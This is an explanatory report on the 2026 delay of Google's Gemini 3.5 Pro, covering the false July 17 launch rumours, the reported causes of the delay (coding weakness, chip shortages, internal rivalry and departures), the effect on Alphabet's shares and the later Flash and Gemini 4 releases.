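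An identifier shows at most that someone at Google had prepared a name for the model, not when Google would release it, and the post didn't reproduce the identifiers. In June, Business Insider's source had given July as the target, but IT之家's account of that story mentions no day. July 17 was also a Friday. In its release log for developers, Google (2026) lists six releases of general-purpose Gemini models between November 2025 and May 2026, all on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. That is only a weak clue that the July 17 date was wrong, but readers could have checked it beforehand.

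On July 15, the model reseller CometAPI cited Polymarket's 62% for July 17 as evidence for the rumour in a guide to the release date. Traders read the same websites, so the articles and the price could reinforce each other without any new information about Google's plans. CometAPI also mentioned a newer leak on X, according to which Google would delay the model until August.

Geeky Gadgets helped spread the July 17 date but probably didn't start it. 快科技's *撞期DS V4 谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro大模型被指17日发布* (2026) reported it on July 5, citing only "the latest news". By July 6, Geeky Gadgets had published it too. Retellings differ on where the site got its story. AInauten's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Leaks with 2 Million Context Window* credits the YouTube channel World of AI, while 卜 credits Universe of AI, the channel behind the June leak. Geeky Gadgets may have published two articles.

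### From a rumoured date to a "confirmed" one

A Tech Times headline mentioned the 2-million-token context window and Deep Think on June 6. On July 6, the X user quoted by IT之家 posted both together with the July 17 launch date. The exact date and number make the post look as if it was copied from an internal document.

The story spread quickly and became less accurate as it did. On July 6, Tamindir reported it in Turkish in *Gemini 3.5 Pro, Aşırı Kalın Kitapları Tek Seferde Okuyabilecek* ("Gemini 3.5 Pro Will Be Able to Read Extremely Thick Books in One Go"). The same day, Jia wrote in *Google's Next Big Move*, a post on a forum of the phone brand iQOO, that the model was "scheduled to officially launch" on July 17 and could add sound effects and music "through Fable". Fable is Anthropic's model, so someone had apparently turned a comparison with a competitor into a feature of Gemini.

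Around July 8, Enterprise DNA wrote that Google "has now confirmed a target launch date". It credited Tech Times and quoted nobody at Google. The same article said the model's specifications came from third-party reporting and testers' accounts and were not officially confirmed.

Other details in Enterprise DNA's article should have made readers suspicious. About a week into July, it said Pro had spent "most of July" in a limited preview. It repeated the $15 and $60 price estimate from June. It also put Deep Think in a $250-a-month subscription, the price Tech Times had given for Google's Ultra plan in June. Two weeks later, *Gemini 3.5 Pro review* (Kharisma, 2026) listed the most expensive plan at $199.99. Enterprise DNA still advised companies to request preview access that week.

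### The 48-hour countdown

On July 16, social media posts said Gemini 3.5 Pro, code-named Cappuccino, would come out within 48 hours. The posts promised the familiar context window and Deep Think mode, and claimed the model had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in Google's internal tests. Xinzhiyuan, the Chinese outlet that had reported the code name in May, described the excitement on July 17.

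The June leak and the first July rumours both placed the model behind GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. 快科技 wrote that 3.5 Pro could not overtake Fable 5, and the leakers cited by 卜 said it would still lose to both rivals on the hardest agentic and long tasks. Ten days later, posts claimed that it had beaten them. Five weeks of extra training can improve a model, but Xinzhiyuan's account of the posts includes no score, test or tester. The code name was two months old and the specifications nearly as old, so the victory was the main new claim, and it had the least evidence.

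The same day, Bloomberg reported that Google was months behind schedule on the model, and Southern (2026) relayed in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* that coding was part of the problem. Geeky Gadgets also changed its story in *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro is Reportedly Delayed by Coding Issues* (Horsey, 2026), this time drawing on a third YouTuber, Wes Roth.

In the summary of its correction, Xinzhiyuan repeated part of the rumour, saying that Google had "originally scheduled" the launch within 48 hours and then suddenly postponed it. Google may have had an internal target of July 17, but nobody produced evidence of one. The summary gave the leakers too much credit by implying that they had been right until Google changed its mind.

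### A review of a model nobody could use

On July 16, nocode.tech's *Google Scrapped Gemini 3.5 Pro and Rebuilt It From Scratch* warned that Google had not confirmed the July 17 date and that the model had no model card or published price. It advised readers to look for the card first on launch day, because until it was published "every leaked number is noise".

nocode.tech then went against its own advice in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Finally Launched*, an undated opinion piece claiming that Google had "finally shipped" the model on July 17. The article listed the rumoured context window and Deep Think as "confirmed features". It also claimed that in "early third-party testing" the model came closer to GPT-5.6 in mathematics and logic but stayed behind it in coding. It named no tester and gave no scores.

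It also said that Google had not publicly confirmed a price, which would be odd for a model on sale. It listed GPT-5.6's context window as 500,000 tokens, although the site's earlier article had listed 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. That error made Gemini's supposed context window look four times as large as GPT-5.6's instead of about twice as large. Most likely, somebody wrote the piece from the rumours, either in advance or assuming that the launch had gone ahead.

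On July 21, Kharisma checked three of Google's own pages:

- The page of Gemini models still showed 3.1 Pro as the flagship, with the label "3.5 Pro coming soon".
- The list of models available to developers had no entry for 3.5 Pro.
- The price page covered 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, but not 3.5 Pro.

Kharisma described these three sources as independent. They all belong to Google, so they are not really independent, but Google is the right authority on what it sells. The release log is also consistent with them. It has no entry between July 6 and July 21, and the July 21 entry announces only Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. It has no later entry for 3.5 Pro up to October 13, when Google released Gemini 4 Argon.

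The log covers only developer access, so by itself it couldn't rule out a release in the Gemini app, but the "coming soon" label and Google's statements to the press make one very unlikely. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* reported on July 20 that the model was still in testing, with no new date. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported a day later that Google had again said it was in testing. The introduction to Google's monthly summary, *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026), highlighted three new Gemini models for agents and a robotics model. Google would have started with 3.5 Pro, its flagship, if it had launched that month.

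### "Scrapped and rebuilt from scratch"

The earliest dated version of the rebuild story also comes from 快科技, which reported on July 5 that the team wanted extra time for new pre-training instead of fine-tuning the old Gemini 2.5 Pro. A day later, 卜 cited Geeky Gadgets for the stronger claim that Google DeepMind had abandoned the 2.5 Pro base and started again. Over the next two weeks, the reported reasons for the delay changed from one article to the next.

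| Date | Source | Supposed faults of the old version | Who supposedly found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5 | 快科技 | None specified | – |
| July 6 | 卜, citing Geeky Gadgets | Mathematics, SVG drawing, image quality | – |
| About July 8 | Enterprise DNA | Mathematics, SVG drawing, image quality | Business testers on Vertex AI |
| July 15 | CometAPI | SVG drawing, tool-calling | – |
| July 16 | nocode.tech | Tool-calling, SVG drawing, mathematics | Business customers on Vertex AI |
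| Undated | nocode.tech | Tool-calling, SVG drawing | Google's engineers |

The fault that nocode.tech considered most important was in "recursive tool-calling", in which a model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and uses it to choose the next call. All agentic coding depends on this, so a flagship model that couldn't do it would have a serious flaw. That makes it strange that the earliest versions of the story don't mention the fault.

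The claim that Google based its next flagship on 2.5 Pro is also odd, because the company already had a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, to build on. Perhaps a leaker meant Gemini 3 Pro and wrote the wrong number, and the websites that repeated the claim didn't notice.

The fault in SVG drawing contradicts the June leak, which listed such drawing among the model's strengths. According to 卜, the same site and channel reported in July that Google had retrained the model partly to improve its SVG drawing. They could have been describing different checkpoints, but if the old version already drew well, poor drawing would have been a weak reason to discard it.

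The reports also left little time for a restart. A later Enterprise DNA article placed it after the June delay, which Business Insider reported on June 24, 23 days before July 17. Google could not plausibly have pre-trained, post-trained and tested a flagship model and finished its safety reviews in just over three weeks. The "two-month rebuild" described by nocode.tech would have had to start around May 19, the day Pichai promised the model for June, and even two months would be extremely fast. Google could have restarted earlier, but then it would have promised the June date with the rebuild already under way.

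No named reporter with sources at Google appears to have supported the story. nocode.tech credited AIToolsRecap, HackerNoon and Geeky Gadgets, which it said were citing unnamed insiders. Enterprise DNA's later article credited Tech Times and 9to5Google with reporting the failures in tool-calling and SVG drawing, but 9to5Google's article of July 16 mentions neither failure. It repeats Bloomberg's report that Google changed the training data in late June and adds that the timeline "suggests that development saw a reset". The reset was 9to5Google's own inference, and a developer can change the data in post-training without discarding the base model.

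The closest support from established media came later. According to Fortune, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had discarded internal candidates for the model because they improved too little on Flash. So Google probably gave up on at least one version of 3.5 Pro. But discarding a candidate is more routine than restarting pre-training, and the reported reason was modest progress, not broken tool-calling. Google may also have trained a new base model in 2026 without saying so, but the detailed story, with its 2.5 Pro base and changing list of faults, is most likely wrong.

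Kharisma rejected the July 17 date and the unannounced specifications, but a diagram in the same review still shows coding, mathematics and hallucination "pushing a from-scratch rebuild".

### Checks that would have caught it

Each stage of the rumour had a different weak point, and none of the checks needed a source inside Google.

1. **The date.** Ask who set it. In early July the answer was a prediction market and some unnamed leakers. Even at 62%, the market left a 38% chance of no release that day, so someone who trusted it still had no reason to write "scheduled".
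2. **The confirmation.** Look for the sentence in which Google confirms it. Google announced the June target in four published statements that anyone could quote. Enterprise DNA had none for July 17.
3. **The launch.** Look for the model's ID and price. Google logged the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro on the days they came out, with an ID that developers could use at once. A developer could have tried to call 3.5 Pro on July 17 and had an answer within a minute.
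4. **The rebuild.** Open the article cited as the source. Anyone who followed Enterprise DNA's credit to 9to5Google would have found one cautious sentence about a "reset".

The first two checks could show only that Google had not promised a July 17 launch. That was reason enough not to plan a purchase around the date, even though it could still have been right, as unconfirmed dates sometimes are.

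## The July report and the explanations for the delay

On July 16, 2026, Julia Love and Davey Alba of Bloomberg reported that Google was months behind schedule on Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was still trying to improve the model, especially at coding. Most later accounts of the delay draw on their story. Current and former employees told them and other reporters about many possible causes, including a shortage of chips and engineers' distrust of AI-written code. Google replied that it was testing the model but gave no reason for the delay.

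### Who said what to Bloomberg

The story combines claims from different people, some much better supported than others. The table uses passages that Siegler quotes in *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans*, and summaries from 9to5Google and The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*.

| Claim | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|
| Google is behind schedule because it is improving the model, particularly in coding | "People familiar with the matter" |
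| Engineers, researchers and managers are frustrated, and many fear losing ground | Ten current and former employees |
| Layers of stakeholders can slow a release | The same ten |
| Google changed the training data in late June, with disappointing results | One person |
| Competing factions slowed the push for AI coding | Two former employees |
| Some engineers want people to write all important code | Former employees |
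| Several divisions are building their own coding tools | People familiar with the work |

The Next Web attributes the whole story to the ten employees, but in the passage Siegler quotes, they describe the frustration and the slow release process. The most specific claim, about the training data, comes from one person, and retellings dramatized it the most. Xinzhiyuan, the Chinese outlet that had covered the 48-hour countdown, described the change of data as an emergency last push before the launch. Bloomberg, as quoted by 9to5Google, wrote only that Google "updated the data being used to train Gemini" and that the results "were disappointing". The quoted text gives no score, so "disappointing" could mean that the model didn't improve, or that it improved but still trailed Anthropic.

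"Months behind schedule" is also ambiguous. Reuters' summary of the story gave June as the original date, and July 16 was only sixteen days after the end of June. Bloomberg may have been counting from the May conference, where many people had expected the model, or from an earlier internal date. Chinese retellings then presented the delay as a forecast, although it had already happened. TechNews' *Gemini 3.5 Pro 傳延後數月發布，Alphabet 股價挫 4.4%* (2026) wrote that the release would come several months later than planned. The forecast turned out to be about right, but it wasn't in Bloomberg's opening sentence.

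Google said in July that partners were helping it test 3.5 Pro and several other models, including a better version of Flash. It also said it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" that were cost-effective for customers. The Chinese site ifeng, in *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), also relayed a sentence about productive talks with the US government on model testing. Google's statement confirmed that outsiders were testing Pro, which makes the June report of early testers more credible.

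No one disputes the coding problem in these quotations. Three weeks later, a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic work, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Together with Pichai's similar admission in May, this is the best evidence that Bloomberg had the main reason right, since a company seldom agrees with an unflattering story based on anonymous sources unless it is true.

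Nolan also wrote that Pro had missed three release deadlines, but Google had announced only the June one. Nolan counted a mid-July date as another, which came from the rumours about July 17.

### Not enough better than Flash

According to Fortune's summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, Google discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash, a cheaper model it was already selling. Bloomberg's sources had instead compared Pro with Google's coding goals.

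Both can be true. Customers need a reason to pay several times as much for Pro as for Flash, and Flash had already beaten the previous Pro model on ten of the thirteen results that Google published for both. As Flash improved, Pro had to be better to justify its price, so a checkpoint that was good enough to release as the flagship in February could have seemed not worth releasing by July.

*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported "industry chatter" that 3.5 Pro was at roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. Opus 4.5's successor scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in February, and 3.5 Flash scored 55 in May. If the chatter was about overall ability, 3.5 Pro was probably no better than the Flash model it was meant to outperform. That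 fits the Journal's report, but chatter is weaker evidence than a measurement, and it may have referred only to coding or to an old checkpoint.

Kan and colleagues also wrote on August 7 that Google had "silently canceled" 3.5 Pro. Google told Nolan around the same time that the model was still in testing. On August 14, Zhitong's *Google launches the new version of Gemini Flash* (2026) repeated the claim more tentatively, saying that Google might have shelved the model.

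### A late start on coding

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google's failure to prioritize coding had caused the delay. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. A DeepMind employee who had worked on model training said almost the same in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, similarly argued that Google had put its resources into search and into models that handle images and sound, and had missed the chance to lead in coding, according to Wallstreetcn's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed, Talent Continues to Leave* (2026).

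This explanation has a lot of support, but probably less than the number of sources suggests. Bloomberg spoke to ten current and former employees, Axios to six and Nolan to four. All were anonymous, so the same person could be in all three articles. The Axios employee and Nolan's engineer sound especially alike.

A late start would have left Google short of data from programmers, which was the explanation Pichai gave in May. Bloomberg's story also gives a reason why Google was partly responsible for the shortage. According to 杨, in *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期*, Google at first restricted its employees from using Gemini to write or analyse code because it feared that proprietary code would leak into the training data. The company later relaxed the rule, but by then it had lost many chances to experiment with the one large group of professional programmers it could observe freely.

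Former employees also described colleagues who took what 9to5Google calls "a more purist stance" and believed that people should write all important code to meet Google's standards. Engineers who won't use a model for important code give it only easy work, so the company never learns where it fails on hard work.

Google's figures suggest that this resistance had mostly failed by 2026. In April, the company said that AI generated 75% of its new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn. The former employees may have been describing the company as it was when they left. But the figure doesn't distinguish a line that an editor completed automatically from a change that an agent planned and tested over an hour, and Google was weak in the second kind of work. Humans also still wrote a quarter of the code, which may well have included the most important parts. The purists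 could explain some of the shortage of data, but they are very unlikely to have delayed a particular model by months.

Customers' choices made the shortage worse. When a customer leaves, Google loses revenue and the record of what went wrong. Rodrigo Davies, a product manager at the design company Figma, praised 3.5 Flash to Bloomberg for its speed and quality. But Freddy Vega, who runs the Latin American education company Platzi, found it slower and more expensive than its predecessor, and his team moved to Anthropic, The Next Web reported.

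### The coding team

Google had noticed the problem before it promised a June release. By April, it had formed a coding team that involved Sergey Brin and DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, The Information reported. Brin urged staff to turn Google's models into "primary developers" of code, according to Fortune's summary. Google called the team "Code Strike", Wallstreetcn wrote. The Journal reported that Google had been moving researchers' time and computing resources to coding since the start of the year.

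Anthropic's June release of Claude Fable 5 is unlikely to have surprised Google and caused the delay by itself, because Google's leaders knew in April that they were behind. Pichai still promised the model for June. Perhaps the leaders expected the team's work to produce results within weeks. If the team started in April, it had roughly ten weeks before the end of June, which is a short time to make up for neglect that one engineer dated to the previous summer.

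The team could also have caused some of the delay. Once Google had put its best people on coding, it may have wanted to wait for their results before releasing a flagship. None of the reports contains evidence of this, but it would fit the decision to change the training data in late June, when the promised month was almost over.

### Why new training data might not have helped

Bloomberg's source did not say which stage of training the new data was for. Three weeks was too short for new pre-training, so the data was probably for post-training or for a short extra round of training of the existing base model.

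Late changes of this kind can fail because reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that succeeds, and there is little to strengthen if every attempt at a task fails.

Long coding tasks make this much harder. Suppose a repair to a large program takes 50 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the model tries each repair 16 times.

- A base model that gets 95% of steps right finishes about 8% of its attempts. It succeeds at least once on about 72% of the tasks, so the training has plenty to work with.
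- A base model that gets 90% of steps right finishes only about 0.5% of its attempts. On 92% of the tasks all 16 attempts fail.

The second model is only slightly worse at each step, but it learns from far fewer tasks. Giving it more problems of the same difficulty would mostly produce more failures. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, and developers can start with easier tasks or give credit for partial solutions, so the actual difference is smaller than in this invented example.

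Developers can also train the model on worked solutions, which helps when it already has most of the skills and needs to learn how to combine them. If the model is poor at analyzing large programs, it may learn to produce repairs that only look correct. Heavy training on one skill late in development can also damage others, which Google would then have to fix before release.

So a weak base model could explain why the new data disappointed, but the sources available in July and August don't establish that it did. Neither Bloomberg's published passages nor the summaries of the Journal's story mention the base model. Sebastian Borgeaud, who led the coding team, had previously run pre-training for Gemini. Google may have chosen him because it suspected the base model, or only because he was a good engineer who was available. Google's later claim that it needed a larger base model is stronger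 evidence, but the company had a new model to promote when it said this.

Another, simpler possibility is that the new data was poor, or that the right data came too late to have much effect by mid-July. Flash improved only a little at repairing real software but a lot at terminal work. Either a weak base model or a shortage of data on large codebases would produce that pattern.

### Scarce computing capacity

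Google was short of computing capacity even though it makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital investment in 2026. The Next Web reported that engineers who tried to use AI in their own work often hit limits because teams were competing for capacity, and some outside customers had the same problem. Google told investors in July that supply remained constrained.

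The Journal's sources said a shortage would hurt Pro more than Flash because modifying Flash takes less capacity than modifying the larger Pro model, so several research teams can test different ideas on Flash in parallel. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the same capacity supports 20 experiments on Flash or 4 on Pro, and each experiment has a one in ten chance of producing a useful improvement. The chance of finding at least one improvement would be 88% for Flash and 34% for Pro.

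This is one of the better explanations because, unlike most of the others, it accounts for how Google kept improving Flash while Pro was stuck. A late start on coding or a slow approval process should have delayed both.

Some researchers were angry that Google sold TPUs to Anthropic while they couldn't get enough capacity for their own projects, according to Zhitong. Kan and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would directly buy more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. They thought Google Cloud had won an internal fight with DeepMind over who got the chips.

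Those sales can't explain a missed deadline in June, since nearly all of the chips would ship afterwards. The hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Google was already renting to Anthropic are more relevant. But some of the shortage came from choices about DeepMind's own projects. Pichai said in July that Google had committed significant computing resources to training Gemini 4. That capacity was not available for fixing Gemini 3.5 Pro.

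Nobody has published how much capacity the Pro team requested or received. SemiAnalysis sells estimates of chip production to investors, so it has a commercial reason to present chips as the main explanation, although it may be right.

### Too many teams

Google puts its models into search, maps, YouTube and many other products, and several layers of stakeholders help prepare each release. The ten employees who spoke to Bloomberg said that this could cause delays. One former employee compared getting every department to move in the same direction to trying to boil an ocean.

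For example, a new checkpoint might be better at coding but worse at summarising search results, so one team would want to release it and another would want it fixed first. The fix would then change the model, and every team would have to test it again. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" that let employees bypass some of this process. One employee told Bloomberg that by 2026 racing was the company's normal state, which left no obvious way to declare an emergency.

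Yet Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, 3.1 Pro in February and 3.5 Flash in May, and its approval process had presumably not become much worse in the few weeks after that. Bureaucracy could have added some weeks to a release that already had problems. If the model really failed Google's own coding targets, the reviews worked as intended.

A more specific problem was that Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were all building AI coding tools for developers, with help from some consumer product teams. 9to5Google linked these efforts to Vertex, AI Studio and Android Studio. Two former employees said that competing factions had slowed Brin and others who wanted to move faster.

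Bloomberg had reported on the scattered coding projects in April, before the delay. That makes this cause more credible than one first mentioned after the deadline had passed. Kavukcuoglu was also working to unite the tools Google's own engineers used, and Google said it had brought most of its developer tools together under Antigravity.

Having several competing coding products could make a model worse at coding only indirectly, by dividing its users. If programmers are spread across several tools, none of them popular, each team has a small and different record of what they do. Anthropic had one well-known product, Claude Code, to learn from. The rivalry between tools is therefore a plausible cause of the data shortage, but not really a separate explanation for the missed date.

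Most Google employees also couldn't easily compare Gemini with Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web reported that the company restricted Claude to some teams, mainly those doing advanced research. Engineers on other teams might know that Gemini was frustrating to use but not how much better Claude was.

### Departures

Google lost two of its most famous researchers in one week in June. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Neither departure is likely to have caused the missed deadline, since Google was already behind in coding in April and Jumper's best-known work was in biology.

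The departures of less famous people may have mattered more. Kan and colleagues wrote in July that most of Gemini's best specialists in reinforcement learning had recently left. If so, Google lost expertise in the stage of training that does the most to make a model good at agentic coding. In the published passage, Kan and colleagues did not name the other specialists or say when they had left.

Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to the delays. Some blamed Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, and others blamed exhaustion from always being a step behind. One of Nolan's engineers had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and thought constant crunch time burned people out.

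Google disputed this. It told Axios that a smaller proportion of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job at Google accepted it. These figures don't settle the matter, because the departure rate counts a Gemini leader the same as a new recruit. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, however, told Wallstreetcn that Gemini has a team of thousands and that people read too much into the departures of a few well-known figures.

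At least at first, the departures were probably more a result of the delay than a cause of it. Former employees told Bloomberg that frustration with Google's competitive position was driving people out. Rivals were also offering shares that might soon be worth a fortune on the stock market. Such departures make the next model harder to finish, which adds to the frustration. In early August, five weeks after the June deadline, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and its longtime chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced his departure the same day.

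### Talks with the US government

According to ifeng's summary of Bloomberg, Google had been discussing 3.5 Pro's capabilities and safety standards for the industry with US officials. A few weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so a similar problem at Google was easy to imagine.

Google's spokesperson called the talks productive. The company does not blame them for the delay in either the English or the Chinese accounts of the statement. If officials had told Google to wait, it would have had some reason to hint at it, since a model that worries the government sounds far more impressive than one that can't code well enough. Google may have been unable to discuss the talks, but the "disappointing" results from new training data and the Journal's report of discarded candidates make it unlikely that a finished model was waiting for permission.

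The talks could still have added time at the end of a delay that began for other reasons. If Google planned to give the government early access to the final version, it would have needed to finish that version first, and each new checkpoint might have required another round of tests.

### How far Alphabet's shares fell

Shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell on July 16 after Bloomberg published its story. Reports of the fall range from about 3% to 5%, mostly because people checked the price at different times. The 5% figure appears in a Yahoo Finance headline collected by an aggregator.

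| Reported fall | Source | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3% | The Next Web | During trading, soon after the story |
| 3.2% | ifeng | During trading; "at one point" |
| 4.7% | 杨 | About half an hour before the close |
| 4.4% | TechNews | The close |
| 4.43% | Xinzhiyuan | Described as a low during trading, but probably the close |
| 5% | Yahoo Finance headline | Not specified; probably rounded |

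杨's article is timestamped 3:28 a.m., presumably Beijing time, which was 3:28 p.m. in New York. The shares were down 4.7% then, so 4.43% can't have been the day's low, although Xinzhiyuan's wording suggests it was. The 4.43% figure matches the 4.4% in TechNews' headline the next day, and the simplest explanation is that both are the closing figure. The 3.2% in ifeng's article, published after the market closed, most likely comes from an early version of Bloomberg's story.

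Siegler put Alphabet's value at $4.2 trillion, so a fall of 4.4% would be about $185 billion. Only part of that was due to Gemini. In another headline, Yahoo Finance also blamed a European Union order, and there is no good way to divide the fall between the two.

The fall was also small compared with the rest of the year. On July 21, Alphabet's shares were down about 9% since late April but still up nearly 13% for 2026, the second-best performance among the seven largest American technology companies, according to Sophia and Singh in *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*. Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told them that Google was "missing the boat on AI coding" but that its strategy was "all about the ecosystem". The next day, the company reported that cloud revenue had grown 82%. Pichai rejected the idea that Google was falling behind on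 the earnings call, Sophia and Cai reported in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*.

### Was Google right to wait?

Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing* that investors and some Google researchers increasingly thought the company was slipping behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan in August that Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Google's models were significantly behind on tests of coding agents.

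Kan and colleagues went much further. They no longer considered DeepMind a frontier laboratory, and put its chance of having the best model again at zero. That is far too confident. Google had led the Intelligence Index in February, six months before they wrote, and they expected Meta and xAI to pass it within months. If those companies could move up so quickly, it is odd to rule out Google doing the same.

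The argument for waiting is that a bad flagship would have helped nobody. Ainauten's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delays Explained* called the decision a good sign, "better late than half-finished", and pointed out that fast, cheap models already cover most teams' daily work. The article is thin, but the Journal's report strengthens its argument. If Pro was barely better than Flash, customers would have paid more for little improvement, and Google would have used scarce chips to run it. Google also had less need to hurry. Hill-Smith thought that winning on model quality was close to existential for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without it because it also had its own chips, cloud business and products.

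These views are compatible, because a company can be losing ground and still be right not to release a particular model. The delay resulted from Google's weakness in coding, and releasing the same model in June would have exposed that weakness without fixing it.

But waiting had one serious drawback. If Google was short of data from programmers, as Pichai said, every month without a competitive coding model sent more of that data to its rivals. Google could have released Pro with an experimental label, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The model would probably have ranked badly, and the press would have reported it. But investors were already reading that Google was behind, and its engineers could have used programmers' complaints to improve the model.

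## Four Flash models, then Gemini 4

By mid-November 2026 Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, and its main Gemini page no longer mentioned the model. Google had released three more Flash models over the summer, after one in May. In October it released Gemini 4 Argon, the first flagship of the next generation, and then three more Gemini 4 models in the next 36 days. Argon was still behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models at coding, but Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google opened to customers four weeks later, nearly matched them.

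### Three more Flash models

On July 21, five days after Bloomberg's report on the delay, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and two specialized models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was for fast, high-volume work such as processing documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber was a version of 3.5 Flash that Google had trained further to find, confirm and fix security flaws. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) lists 3.6 Flash at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, slightly cheaper than its predecessor.

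The new Flash model also took fewer reasoning steps and made fewer tool calls in long jobs. Google said in its release log that this resolved developers' complaints about wordy output. In June, Business Insider's source had said that Google was taking a similar complaint into account in its work on Pro.

Two more releases followed quickly.

| Model | Release | Days since the last one | Input / output price per million tokens |
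|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | – | $1.50 / $9.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | 63 | $1.50 / $7.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 23 | $0.75 / $3.75 (introductory) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 20 | $0.75 / $3.75 (introductory) |

The output price fell by 58% in less than three months, after Google had tripled it in May.

Google could work this fast partly because it was modifying existing models. No company could pre-train a new base model every three weeks. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), describes 3.7 Flash as based on 3.6 Flash, with "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". Google had built 3.5 Flash on Gemini 3 Flash in the same way.

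According to Fortune, Google said that long-running loops of AI agents had sped up work on 3.8 Flash, and that these loops "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". In May, Google had described such a loop only for two agents that built and played a game, and in August it described one for training a robotics model. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called 3.8 Flash "one giant leap for RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version does so again). Google's statement doesn't specify how much of the improvement came from the loops and how much from people's own work.

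### Why Flash kept improving

Flash takes less computing capacity to modify than Pro, so more teams could test changes to it at once. If the agent loops worked as Google described, they would have widened that advantage, because each round of refinement requires changing and retesting the model. In a hypothetical example, a round takes one day on Flash and five on Pro, and each round removes 3% of the model's remaining errors. After 20 days, Flash has completed 20 rounds and makes 46% fewer errors, while Pro has completed four and makes 11% fewer. Fortune also raised the possibility that such methods are easier to use on the smaller models.

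Customers wanted cheap models too. Google's developer services processed about 22 billion tokens per minute in the second quarter, up from 16 billion in the first. Pichai called Flash the company's "workhorse" series. In September, Google restricted the old Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, saying this would help it "maintain sufficient capacity". A company trying to maintain capacity has good reason to focus on the model that serves the most requests per chip.

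Google's discarded Pro candidates had already failed to meet its standard, and each new Flash model also raised that standard. If a Pro checkpoint took two months to finish, developers who set out to beat 3.6 Flash could have ended up competing with 3.8 Flash.

### The same coding score for a fifth of the price

3.8 Flash's best result was on DeepSWE v1.1, which tests whether a coding agent can turn a short request into a working change to an existing codebase. Google had been furthest behind on similar work in the spring. According to Fortune, 3.8 Flash solved about 74% of the tasks on its high reasoning setting, and so did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on its maximum setting. The margins of error overlapped. Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task and Opus $11.84.

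Those averages include failed attempts, so the cost of a successful repair is somewhat higher:

- Flash costs $2.36 ÷ 0.74, or about $3.19 per solved task.
- Opus costs $11.84 ÷ 0.74, or about $16.
- A budget of $1,000 pays for about 314 solved tasks with Flash and 63 with Opus.

A customer could also run Flash twice on every task for $4.72, less than half the price of one attempt with Opus. At least one of the two attempts would succeed on 93% of tasks if the failures were independent, but the real benefit would be smaller because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, and somebody has to work out which attempt is correct.

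3.8 Flash used more output tokens and took more steps than Opus, so its cost advantage came entirely from its low price per token. At 3.6 Flash's prices, which are double, it would cost roughly $4.72 per task, still about 40% of the price of Opus. The extra work also made it more expensive than 3.7 Flash, which has the same token prices. Artificial Analysis found that 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task at high reasoning.

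Google DeepMind claimed on its product page, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, that the model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE. It tied with Opus 5 on that benchmark, and for most buyers a tie at a fifth of the price would be more useful than a lead of a few points.

But in early September, 3.8 Flash ranked only tenth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and no Google model ranked higher. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had just passed it, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote on X: "I really hate to say it, but…gemini who?"

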